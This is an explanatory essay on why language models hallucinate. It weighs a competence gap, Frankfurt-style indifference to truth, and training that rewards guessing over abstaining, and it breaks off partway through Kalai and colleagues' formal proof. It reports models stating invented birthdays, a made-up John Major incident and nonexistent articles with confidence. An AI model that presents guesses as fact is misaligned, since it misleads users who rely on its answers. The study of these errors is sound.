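# Whether language model hallucination reflects indifference to truth or a competence gap

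## What the question asks and what would answer it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give false answers as fluently and confidently as true ones. These answers are usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. They asked for a date only "if you know". In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

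The model had no correct date to give, or could not retrieve it, but it named one anyway, although the prompt had all but invited it to decline. The missing date is easy to explain, since few documents are likely to mention a computer scientist's birthday. Researchers disagree about why the model didn't decline. Perhaps it could not tell that it was guessing, or nothing in the way it produces text depends on whether the text is true, or its training had rewarded guessing more than admitting ignorance.

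### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a huge body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in a likely way but does not consistently answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Pretraining does not label sentences as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the Kalai paper, points out that the model is given only examples of fluent language.

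The finished model produces one token at a time, a token being roughly a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "I knocked my pencil off of my". A model might give "desk" a probability of 50%, "table" 10%, "notebook" 5%, and "legislate" next to nothing. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick a token other than the most probable one. If a model spreads its probability over many dates, each run can produce a different one, which is enough to explain the three birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears so often in the training text that nearly all the probability should fall on one date.

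Calibration is the match between the probability that a model gives its answers and how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being an unknown birthday. Calibration alone also does not prevent falsehoods. When the software draws from those equal probabilities, it outputs one definite date, and the reader sees the date without the probabilities.

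A model can avoid stating a falsehood by abstaining, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI compared two of its smaller models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Because the two models gave nearly the same share of correct answers, a difference in stored facts can hardly explain why o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong ones, even though some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

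### Hallucination and confabulation

The word "hallucination" came to language models from machine translation. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), researchers noticed that the first neural translation systems sometimes produced fluent output that had little to do with the source sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) credits the idea to a 2019 translation paper, though the table of definitions in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) starts in 2017. Either way, researchers judged the output against the source text. When they applied the word to automatic summaries, a statement that the original document did not support counted as a hallucination even if it was true. A chatbot often has no source document, so researchers gradually came to judge output against facts about the world instead.

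Researchers never settled on one definition of "hallucination." Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest grouped confident errors with expressions of uncertainty, but a model that answers "I don't know" has not made the kind of error this question is about. The narrower definition is more useful here, so a hallucination means a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact.

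Critics of the word "hallucination" object mostly to its origin in perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, note that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* uses the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyes usually do connect him to the world, and this time they fail. The essay argues that a chatbot was never trying to represent the world, so it cannot fail in this way. Landes also objects that "hallucination" implies a defect in something that normally works, when a model runs the same process for its true answers and its false ones.

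Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation". Psychiatrists have widely used the word since about 1900 for false accounts that patients, such as those with dementia or brain injury, give without recognising them as false. In a language model, it means filling a gap in knowledge with an invented answer, without intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons for the term's popularity: it does not suggest that models perceive anything, it is gentler on people with mental illness, and healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory.

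The term "confabulation" has critics too. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that specialists still disagree about what confabulation is. Even the narrow sense that seems to fit best, a false memory of one's own past, requires a personal past, which a chatbot lacks. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) accepts that patients and models behave similarly in that both fill gaps coherently, but finds no similarity in the mechanism.

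Technical papers also use "confabulation" for different things. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use the term only for errors that persist through every rephrasing of the question. They would not call the sotorasib error a confabulation, because the right answer on another run shows that the model can retrieve the fact.

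The dispute over what to call language models' false statements reflects a dispute over what causes them. "Hallucination" suggests a malfunction, "confabulation" suggests a gap in memory, and "bullshit", the word that Landes and Scientific American favour, suggests that truth played no part. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three as metaphors, which is reasonable but doesn't explain what causes the false statements.

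### Three readings of a false answer

On the competence-gap reading, a model gives a false answer because it lacks the knowledge or doesn't recognise that it lacks it. This reading implies that the model would have abstained if it had been able to tell that it had no date for Kalai.

The indifference reading takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech without concern for truth. On this reading, a language model's outputs depend too little, or not at all, on what is true or on what the model represents as true. These two can differ. If a model repeats a popular misconception because its training text was full of it, the output is false but may still match exactly what the model represents as true.

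The third reading is rewarded guessing, which Kalai and colleagues made prominent. Like many school exams, training and grading give points for right answers and usually none for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns nothing.

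These readings describe different things and are compatible, though they are often presented as rivals. A competence gap concerns the information a model has, indifference concerns what its output depends on, and rewarded guessing concerns how the model came to be that way. All three could apply to the birthday answer: DeepSeek-V3 lacked the date, gave one regardless, and had been trained to do so. Kalai and colleagues combine two of these readings, tracing the errors first to facts that pretraining cannot supply and then to tests that penalise abstention. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the same two, describing confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge under training that rewards fluent answers.

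The disagreement is over whether the model would have answered differently if its internal state had indicated that it lacked the date.

### Four questions to ask

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model had a fact by asking for it in 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and several settings for choosing tokens, none of which added information. If any version produced the right answer, the fact was accessible. If none did, the fact was probably absent or out of reach, although another paraphrase might have produced it. The accessible and inaccessible labels stopped changing after about ten paraphrases.

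The test is weak when a question has few possible answers. Thirty independent random guesses at a birthday have about an 8% chance of including the right date at least once, and thirty guesses at a yes-or-no question are nearly certain to include the right answer. For the typical question that Kim and colleagues classed as accessible, only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases got a correct answer, depending on the model, and some of those correct answers may be luck.

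**Did the model have a signal that it lacked the fact?** A signal is any difference in the model's probabilities or internal activity between an answer it knows and one it is making up. Researchers also use these probabilities and activity to estimate what a model represents as true, which they call its "internal belief", though they dispute whether it is belief in the full sense. When a model is asked for Kalai's birthday three times and gives different dates, the variation is a signal to the person asking. Only measurement can show whether the model has an equivalent signal available within a single run.

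**Did that signal affect the answer?** A model might have an accurate internal signal that it doesn't know a date and still give one. So besides finding the signal, researchers have to show that answers change when the signal changes, preferably by changing it deliberately. A correlation alone could have another source, such as the difficulty of the question.

Companies seldom publish enough detail about their post-training for outsiders to tell what it rewarded. The best evidence comes from training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing how often each version guesses.

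The readings make different predictions for these questions:

| | Competence gap | Indifference to truth | Rewarded guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model have the fact? | No, or it could not retrieve it | Sometimes; falsehoods also occur where it did | Usually not; guesses cluster where the model is unsure |
| Did it have a signal that it lacked the fact? | No, or only a weak one | Possibly; the most radical version allows none | Quite possibly |
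| Did the signal affect the answer? | Yes, as far as the signal went | No, or too little | Only where a wrong answer costs something |
| What had training rewarded? | Matters little; more knowledge or a better signal would help more | Convincing or pleasing text, true or not | Any answer over an abstention |

The best way to separate the readings is to test whether the signal affects the answer, since a competence gap and indifference predict opposite results. Rewarded guessing is harder to identify because the same rewards could produce two different models. One would consider the penalty for an error each time, and would abstain if told that errors lose points. The other would have a fixed habit of answering whatever its instructions, so its answers would look very much like those of an indifferent model.

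The birthday case does not settle the question on its own. DeepSeek-V3 very probably did not have the date, since a well-learned date would have come up more than once in three tries. The words "if you know" allowed it to abstain, but it answered anyway, which is slight evidence against the idea that it recognised its ignorance and acted on it. But a model would have behaved the same way whether it had no usable signal that it lacked the date or had one and ignored it.

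The distinction matters first because the two problems need different fixes. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, the correction methods worked far better on errors that some rephrasing could fix than on errors that persisted through every rephrasing. More knowledge or a search engine can help a model that lacks a fact, but neither will do much for one that already detects that it lacks the fact and answers anyway.

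The distinction between indifference and a competence gap matters for what one can infer about the system. Someone who misremembers a birthday has revealed little more than a gap in his knowledge. Someone who is aware that he has no idea, but names a date anyway, has revealed how he treats the truth when an answer is wanted, and a listener would sensibly trust him less on other subjects too. The same holds for a language model, whether or not it has a mind. If its falsehoods come from gaps, its reliability should follow its knowledge, and users can learn which subjects to check. If it disregards what it represents as true, it can give false answers even on subjects it has learned well, and training it on more facts would not fix the problem.

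## The argument that language models are indifferent to truth

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "consummate bullshitter" and added that he meant the word technically. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) quotes him as an early example of a comparison many writers made. The technical meaning comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, republished as a book in 2005. Whether that meaning fits a language model depends partly on which of two things Frankfurt meant.

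### Lying and bullshitting

A liar has to pay attention to the truth. A man who lies about where he spent the evening needs a view about where he was, because he wants his listener to believe something else. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to whether what he says is true. In Fisher's example, a politician visiting a town says that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know whether they do (the town may owe everything to its natural resources), and he only cares that the audience thinks he is sincere. The remark could easily be true, but he would have made it even if it were false. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lies, because a liar at least has to take the truth into account.

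Frankfurt described the bullshitter in two ways that are not quite consistent. Sometimes he requires only a lack of concern with how things really are. Elsewhere he also requires the bullshitter to misrepresent himself. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes at length, he writes that the bullshitter need not deceive us about the facts, or about what he believes, but always misrepresents "what he is up to". The bullshitter pretends to be trying to report the truth and hides that he has no great interest in it.

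Some of Frankfurt's own examples fail this positive condition. *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?* (Gorrieri, 2024) retells the best known of them. In the 1930s Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge, had her tonsils out and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted, and replied that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes the disgust seriously for the sake of argument, and says Pascal's fault was that she wasn't even trying to get things right. But she was hardly trying to deceive Wittgenstein about her knowledge of dogs. Frankfurt also counts advertising among the classic sources of bullshit, yet the people who made cigarette adverts with cowboys did not expect anyone to think that they personally believed smokers were brave.

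Many philosophers have therefore dropped the positive condition. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* names Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis among them, and objects that Frankfurt called this condition the bullshitter's only indispensable characteristic. Frankfurt conceded in 2002, in a reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that there may be more than one kind of bullshit.

*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* quotes another passage from Frankfurt that connects the two conditions. Bullshitters, he writes, care first about whether their words succeed in manipulating people, and "correspondingly" they are more or less indifferent to whether the words are true. On this account, they are indifferent to truth because they want something else more. A program without a mind might lack concern for truth without wanting anything else. Much of the dispute about ChatGPT is over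 whether what such a program produces should still be called bullshit.

### From Frankfurt to ChatGPT

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* that language models are indifferent to truth.

1. Developers build language models to produce likely, convincing text. They do not build them to represent the world.
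2. Lying requires some concern with truth, because a liar wants others to believe what he himself believes to be false. Hallucinating requires it too, because someone who hallucinates is trying to perceive what is there and failing.
3. Models have no such concern, so their false statements are neither lies nor hallucinations.
4. Any utterance that a speaker produces with indifference to its truth is bullshit. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, and soft bullshit if he does not.
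5. A model either has intentions or has none. If it has none, it trivially does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they presumably match its design, which is to sound like a person. Either way it is indifferent to truth, and its output is at least soft bullshit.
6. If it does have intentions, then sounding like a person involves misleading readers into thinking that they are dealing with something that has beliefs and an agenda. In that case the output is hard bullshit.

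The distinction between soft and hard bullshit keeps both of Frankfurt's descriptions by treating them as separate kinds. It also lets the three philosophers avoid deciding whether ChatGPT has a mind. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a recorded explanation of the paper, Humphries doubts that models are approaching general intelligence, but points out that if they were, the verdict would be worse, because they would really be intending to deceive us.

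Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue more tentatively for hard bullshit, and they do so in two ways. The first is that training resembles artificial selection, and many philosophers think that selection gives things functions and something like aims. The second uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means attributing to a system whatever beliefs and goals best predict its behaviour. They think we predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we assume it wants to tell the truth, and better if we assume it is trying to pass for a normal conversation partner.

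That second argument makes an empirical claim, so its strength can vary between models. It predicts DeepSeek-V3's behaviour well. When asked for someone's birthday, the model gave a date even though it lacked the information, as someone concerned with appearances would. The argument fits OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini less well, because that model abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions. A normal conversation partner might also say "I don't know" half the time on a quiz that hard, but then the two attributions make the same prediction and the stance gives no reason to prefer the bullshit one.

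The three authors also argue that the word "hallucination" does harm. In their Scientific American essay, where they make the comparison with Macbeth's dagger, they criticize it as a metaphor. In the paper they focus more on its consequences. They say it feeds exaggerated claims about what models can do and, as the journalist Benj Edwards had noted, lets companies blame the model for errors that are their own responsibility. They reject Edwards's alternative, "confabulation", because it too suggests that something exceptional happens when an answer is false. Their main objection is that "hallucination" suggests the wrong remedy, because if a model is misperceiving the world, the obvious fix is to connect it to real sources.

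### Whether databases cure the problem

Hicks, Humphries and Slater considered two ways of connecting a model to a database. Developers can train the model on the database's contents, but this only makes it more likely to produce similar text. They can also let the model query the database while it answers. The model then writes the query and the reply by the same prediction that produces all its other text, so it can write the wrong query or misreport the result. As evidence, Hicks and colleagues cited 2023 tests of GPT-4 connected to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers to mathematical and factual questions. The connection moderately improved GPT-4's mathematics, but it still often failed on multi-step problems. They also reported that models connected to search engines were still fairly likely to invent information.

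The mathematical example is out of date, since the leading models of 2026 routinely handle calculations with several stages. The record on factual questions is more mixed. Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws*, written soon after the paper appeared, reported that retrieval from databases had already reduced hallucinations in many contexts but that they persisted, and pointed to Wired's investigation of Perplexity, an AI search tool. Search has since become a standard feature of commercial chatbots, but in 2025 OpenAI still described hallucinations as "stubbornly hard to fully solve". The three were right that databases would not cure the problem, but they were too pessimistic about how much databases would help.

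The improvement also matters for the diagnosis, because giving a model more information would change nothing if its answers did not depend on information about the world at all. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can reply that a retrieved document makes the true continuation more convincing, and that the model still isn't trying to convey what the document contains. This reply is consistent with all the observed behavior, but it removes the practical difference between their diagnosis and a competence gap, since both now predict that supplying the missing fact will usually improve the answer.

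### Training that never mentions truth

The argument first infers how a model behaves from how it is trained. Pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, but this would make the model insensitive to truth only if truth had no effect on the text, and truth often does affect the text.

One can make "sensitive" precise. An answer *x* is sensitive to a fact if the model would be more likely to give *x* in a world where *x* is true than in a world where it is false:

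P(model answers *x* | *x* is true) > P(model answers *x* | *x* is false)

If the French had made Lyon their capital centuries ago, books and websites would name Lyon, and so would a model trained on them. The answer "Paris" is therefore sensitive to the fact. If Adam Kalai had been born in March instead of autumn, DeepSeek-V3 would presumably have produced the same scatter of dates, so its answers to that question are not sensitive to the fact. Because the same model, with the same training objective, is sensitive to one fact and not to the other, the objective alone cannot settle whether the model is indifferent to truth.

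Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a language model to a compass. A compass needle responds only to the earth's magnetic field, but people can use it to find geographic north because magnetic and geographic north are usually in similar directions. In the same way, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. A compass becomes misleading near the magnetic pole, where the two directions can differ greatly. The comparison suggests that a language model's probable text is likewise less likely to be true where documents are scarce or where many of them repeat the same mistake.

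Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate part of this objection. They accept that true sentences are more likely continuations than false ones if people are more accurate than chance, but reply that a human bullshitter can beat chance too, since good bullshit usually contains some truth. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a politician who praises every town he visits will often be right, many towns being pleasant, but would praise a miserable one too, whereas the model would not have answered "Paris" if the facts had been different.

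A better human parallel is a salesman who tells the truth whenever it helps him sell. His statements depend on the facts even though he cares only about the sale. So "indifferent to truth" can describe either what someone wants or what their statements depend on. Researchers can measure the second in a model without first settling whether the model wants anything. The Bullshit Index, for instance, measures how little a model's claims depend on its internal beliefs.

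Developers have also changed what they train for. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say a model's goal is to produce a normal-seeming response to a prompt. neonvagabond.xyz's *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary*, a post on a personal blog, replies that this is no longer accurate, because post-training now directly rewards correct answers in mathematics and correct computer code. The objection holds for those subjects, where a program can check the answer and the reward therefore depends on being right. Birthdays and court cases are harder to check automatically, and showing that accuracy in mathematics and code carries over to them would take separate evidence.

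The disagreement about training rests on a disagreement about function. Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea of a "proper function" to argue instead that designers intend a model to produce true sentences relevant to the user's query. If that is right, a false answer is a malfunction, which restores part of what "hallucination" was supposed to imply.

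*Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge 2025) also criticises the argument by considering the functions of artefacts. It distinguishes several philosophical models of function, drawing on Larry Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. Wright holds, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump blood because that is why animals have hearts. Houkes and Vermaas connect an artefact's function to people's plans for using it.

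These accounts can assign different functions to a chatbot. Under Wright's test, ChatGPT's function is whatever effect or effects explain why OpenAI keeps running it and training its successors. The explanation is probably a mixture, since people like its fluency and also return because it is often right. If function depends on plans for use, it varies with the user. Someone who asks for a birthday wants to learn a fact, while someone who asks for a short story does not. None of this shows that ChatGPT's function is to tell the truth, but "designed to be convincing rather than accurate" is a contestable interpretation of a product with several purposes, and the rest of the argument depends on that interpretation.

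### Concern in a thing that may have no concerns

According to the fifth step, a model without intentions is indifferent to truth simply because it intends nothing, but the same is true of a rock. Hicks, Humphries and Slater raise this objection and agree that it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech, and that its design makes bullshit effective in a way that the design of a pen or a dictionary does not.

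A talking calculator that announces that seven eights are fifty-six has no attitude towards the truth of that sentence, though the sentence looks like an assertion and people believe it. If indifference is only the absence of an attitude, the calculator is as indifferent as ChatGPT, although it is never wrong. It would be sensible to exclude the calculator because its makers designed it to give right answers, but then the argument depends on the disputed claim about design, and the lack of concern for truth makes no difference.

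Several critics think that the word "indifferent" does not apply to language models. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, calls this use of the word a category mistake, like saying that a mathematical function is indifferent to its output. Fisher argues that even if a mindless thing can count as indifferent, it has to say something before it can be indifferent to the truth of what it says, and philosophers usually hold that saying something requires intentions. Stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", but they have not said anything.

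Tigard (2025) argues that recent accounts conclude too quickly that models are bullshitting, and that anyone who makes the charge must understand both how models work and what bullshit is. According to an Ethical Psychology blog post about the paper, also titled *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025), model output may resemble bullshit in its lack of concern for truth, but models lack the intentions and aims that Frankfurt attributes to bullshitters. This is a good objection to calling ChatGPT a hard bullshitter without first showing that it has intentions. It has less force against the charge of soft bullshit, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater defined so as not to require those aims. Routledge similarly complains that the replies before his own either do not meet the argument on its own terms or do so only in part.

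Routledge questions whether soft bullshit is a kind of bullshit. He argues that Frankfurt's interest was moral, because institutions depend on respect for truth and the bullshitter undermines that respect by pursuing some ulterior motive. Without the motive, the idea loses its point. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song are both indifferent to whether their words are true, but neither is bullshitting. Chatbots have biases from their training culture and their owners, but a bias is not a motive and need not involve indifference to truth.

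Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that an actor is not asserting anything, whereas ChatGPT's answers at least look like assertions. They need to limit their definition to something like assertions anyway. In *Output first*, a talk at a philosophy conference in July, Wyatt (2026) notes that the definition covers any "utterance", and that a person who asks a question is also unconcerned with whether the question is true. The three presumably meant only assertions, but then they have to explain how a thing without intentions can assert, which is Fisher's difficulty again.

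Gorrieri accepts that bullshit needs an ulterior motive. By her definition, a bullshitter disregards truth, does not disclose this, and serves some further purpose. She argues that ChatGPT meets all three requirements, and that the further purpose is OpenAI's interest in keeping users in the chat. The motive therefore belongs to the company, and Mark Liberman of Language Log similarly speaks of "bullshit by proxy". The second requirement has become harder to meet since 2024. She argued that ChatGPT met it by presenting every answer with confidence, which a model that abstains on half of the questions no longer does.

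Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. If they are right, the case for soft bullshit can no longer rest on the claim that the model intends nothing. We would then have to find out what it does intend. Its training objective would be poor evidence of that, just as the fact that natural selection favoured reproduction is poor evidence of what people intend when they answer a question.

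### Models that check before they answer

Fisher keeps the comparison with bullshit but does not rely on mental states. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without having assessed that content for truth or falsity. "Propositional content" means a claim that could be true or false, so the model does not have to be a speaker to meet the definition. Requiring a fact-seeking prompt excludes fiction, because someone who asks for a story does not expect facts. Whether a model meets the definition then depends on whether available information that would confirm or refute a claim constrains whether the model outputs it.

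By this definition, a model bullshits whenever it generates text by unconstrained next-word prediction. Models work this way by default, so Fisher agrees with much of the Glasgow argument, but she disagrees that they must always work this way. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, an incident she had no reason to think had happened. It described a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, a misstep near some foliage, photographers, and a soaked but good-natured Major. When she sent the same prompt in November, ChatGPT answered that it knew of no such incident and suggested that she might be misremembering. It looked as if the program had begun to check its answers, though she adds that other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts.

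A model could check its claims by writing a draft that the user doesn't see, comparing it with reference texts, and deleting or flagging whatever fails. It could also recognise a fact-seeking question at the start and pass it to a search engine or Wolfram|Alpha, or reply only with a pointer to an authoritative source. Fisher holds that a model answering in any of these ways is no longer bullshitting, even if its answer is false and its source is bad. People with poor evidence are often wrong without being bullshitters. Fisher also imagines a model that checks its claims and releases only those it has found to be false, which would be closer to lying.

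Her account improves on a bare lack of concern because it allows two models, or two versions of one model, to differ. It also separates reliability from regard for truth, as any account of bullshit should. But it leaves "assessed" vague. Someone asked for the capital of France normally answers "Paris" from memory without checking, and nobody would call that bullshit. If earlier learning counts as assessment for a person, we need a reason why training on thousands of documents that name Paris should not count for a model.

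Fisher's examples are mostly external checks. A model might also have an internal signal that it is unsure of a date, and that signal might determine whether it gives the date or abstains. The signal could naturally count as information constraining the output, even though the model has consulted no outside source. Determining whether a model bullshits in Fisher's sense would then require measuring what happens inside it, as well as observing whether it opens a search engine.

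### True answers and rare facts

Frankfurt allows that bullshit can be true, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that ChatGPT is therefore bullshitting even when it is right. Others have maintained this position since Kalai and colleagues attributed hallucination to rewarded guessing. *Humility and hallucinations*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Bachelor, the student newspaper of Wabash College in Indiana, discusses their paper and rejects the idea that a model reasons about information and only sometimes makes things up.

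This creates a problem for bullshit as an explanation of errors. A model tends to be right about Einstein's birthday and wrong about Kalai's. If both answers are soft bullshit, produced by the same process with the same indifference, the indifference cannot explain why one is right and the other wrong. The difference is very likely because the training text mentions Einstein's birthday far more often, and that explanation does not depend on whether the model is indifferent to truth.

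Hicks, Humphries and Slater might answer that they wanted to tell people how to treat language models, not to explain which answers are false. They conclude that we should be wary of relying on any of the output. That is a sound warning for a lawyer about to file citations from a chatbot, but it is too blunt as general advice. Users would have to be as cautious about the capital of France as about an obscure person's birthday, and they do better if they learn which kinds of question models often get wrong.

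Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) object to this lack of discrimination. According to Wyatt, they agree that models sometimes produce bullshit but want to identify it by flaws in the output, such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic or false profundity. They give three reasons. First, models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent, though they still produce some rubbish. Second, judging the output avoids comparing a model to a person who could have cared about the truth and didn't. Third, it allows some answers to count as bullshit and others not.

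Wyatt illustrates the last reason with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Anthropic's chatbot Claude reads a draft paper and finds real flaws that the writer had missed. People would naturally call the list bullshit but not the feedback, yet both are bullshit on the Glasgow definition. Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, also study the text itself. They propose that chatbots play a "language game of bullshit" and use statistical analysis to look for its features.

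Gunkel and Coghlan did not work out a full definition, so Wyatt tries to supply one. He starts from the philosopher Florian Cova's definition of bullshit as an assertion that seems at first to contribute something interesting to an inquiry but turns out to contribute much less when a minimally competent person looks closely. Cova's example is a waiter who describes sardines in oil as the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name tracks the truth, since an experienced diner could guess roughly what is in the dish. If Cova is right to call it bullshit, then showing that a model tracks truth, as Routledge does with his compass, still counts against indifference but does not show that the model's output is free of bullshit in every sense of the word.

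Wyatt simplifies Cova's definition of bullshit to say that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. On these definitions, a model can be bullshitting on one kind of question and not on another. If a wrong answer to a factual question furthers no aim of the person asking, then o4-mini, which got most of the SimpleQA questions wrong, was bullshitting throughout the test, even when it was right. It would not be bullshitting when naming European capitals. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters "in only a rather weak sense".

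Wyatt's definition fits ordinary usage better than the Glasgow one, but it classifies too many things as bullshit. A careful scientist whose instrument has an undetected fault may report a number that furthers no aim of her inquiry. By Wyatt's definition the report is bullshit, although she has done everything that respect for truth requires. Frankfurt's idea was useful because it distinguished her from someone who had made the number up. A definition based only on the output cannot distinguish a competence gap from indifference, and Wyatt deliberately sets aside questions about the underlying process.

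He returns to the process in his last pair of examples. He imagines a model trained only on medical articles and trained to answer every query. A user asks when Sally Hemings, a woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. The medical articles contain nothing about her, so the model is disposed to produce bullshit. Another model has learned a great deal about early American history and is trained to answer only when it has the relevant information. It will probably get the year right. The two models differ in the information they have and in whether their training allowed them to abstain. Those differences are enough to explain why the first model invents a year, and neither difference is an attitude towards truth.

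## How pretraining turns missing knowledge into false statements

A model that learns only to predict text will invent facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this for a simplified setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They and two colleagues extended the proof in the 2025 preprint that contains the birthday example. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the current version, published in Nature. The proofs are the formal basis for the competence-gap reading because they tie the rate of false statements to how much information the training text lacks.

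### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala use the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. The web is full of posts like this, and new ones keep appearing. A program that predicts text well, such as a phone keyboard, should therefore give some probability to lunch posts it has never seen, and should offer "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that generates text from the same probabilities will write that some random person ate some random lunch. This is almost certainly false, because a predictor has to spread its probability over many possible events, most of which didn't happen.

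This applies to what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. That 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to a pair it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about systematic facts.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, called monofacts. If half of all posts about lunch describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunch posts it writes. The proof assumes a setting that favours the model: the training documents contain no errors, the world never changes, each document contains at most one fact, and no user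 asks a leading question. The proof does not depend on the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models.

The first version left out users' questions and the answer "I don't know", which both matter for chatbots. The later versions include them and derive the result from a more general one about judging whether a text is valid.

### From writing text to judging it

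Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July" belongs to E, while "I don't know Adam Kalai's birthday" belongs to V. They then set up a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid, which asks whether a given text is valid. Half of the test texts are valid, sampled in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. The other half are sampled from E, with every error equally likely.

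Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise to reject it. Nobody has to build this classifier, since it is only a way of reading the model's probabilities. The theorem relates its mistakes to the model's own:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

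- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- The misclassification rate is how often the accept-or-reject rule gets the test wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday question it is 2/364, or about 0.5%, because the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know". (With several questions, one takes the largest number of valid responses to any question and the smallest number of errors.)
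- δ is miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that the rule accepts and the share of the training text that it accepts.

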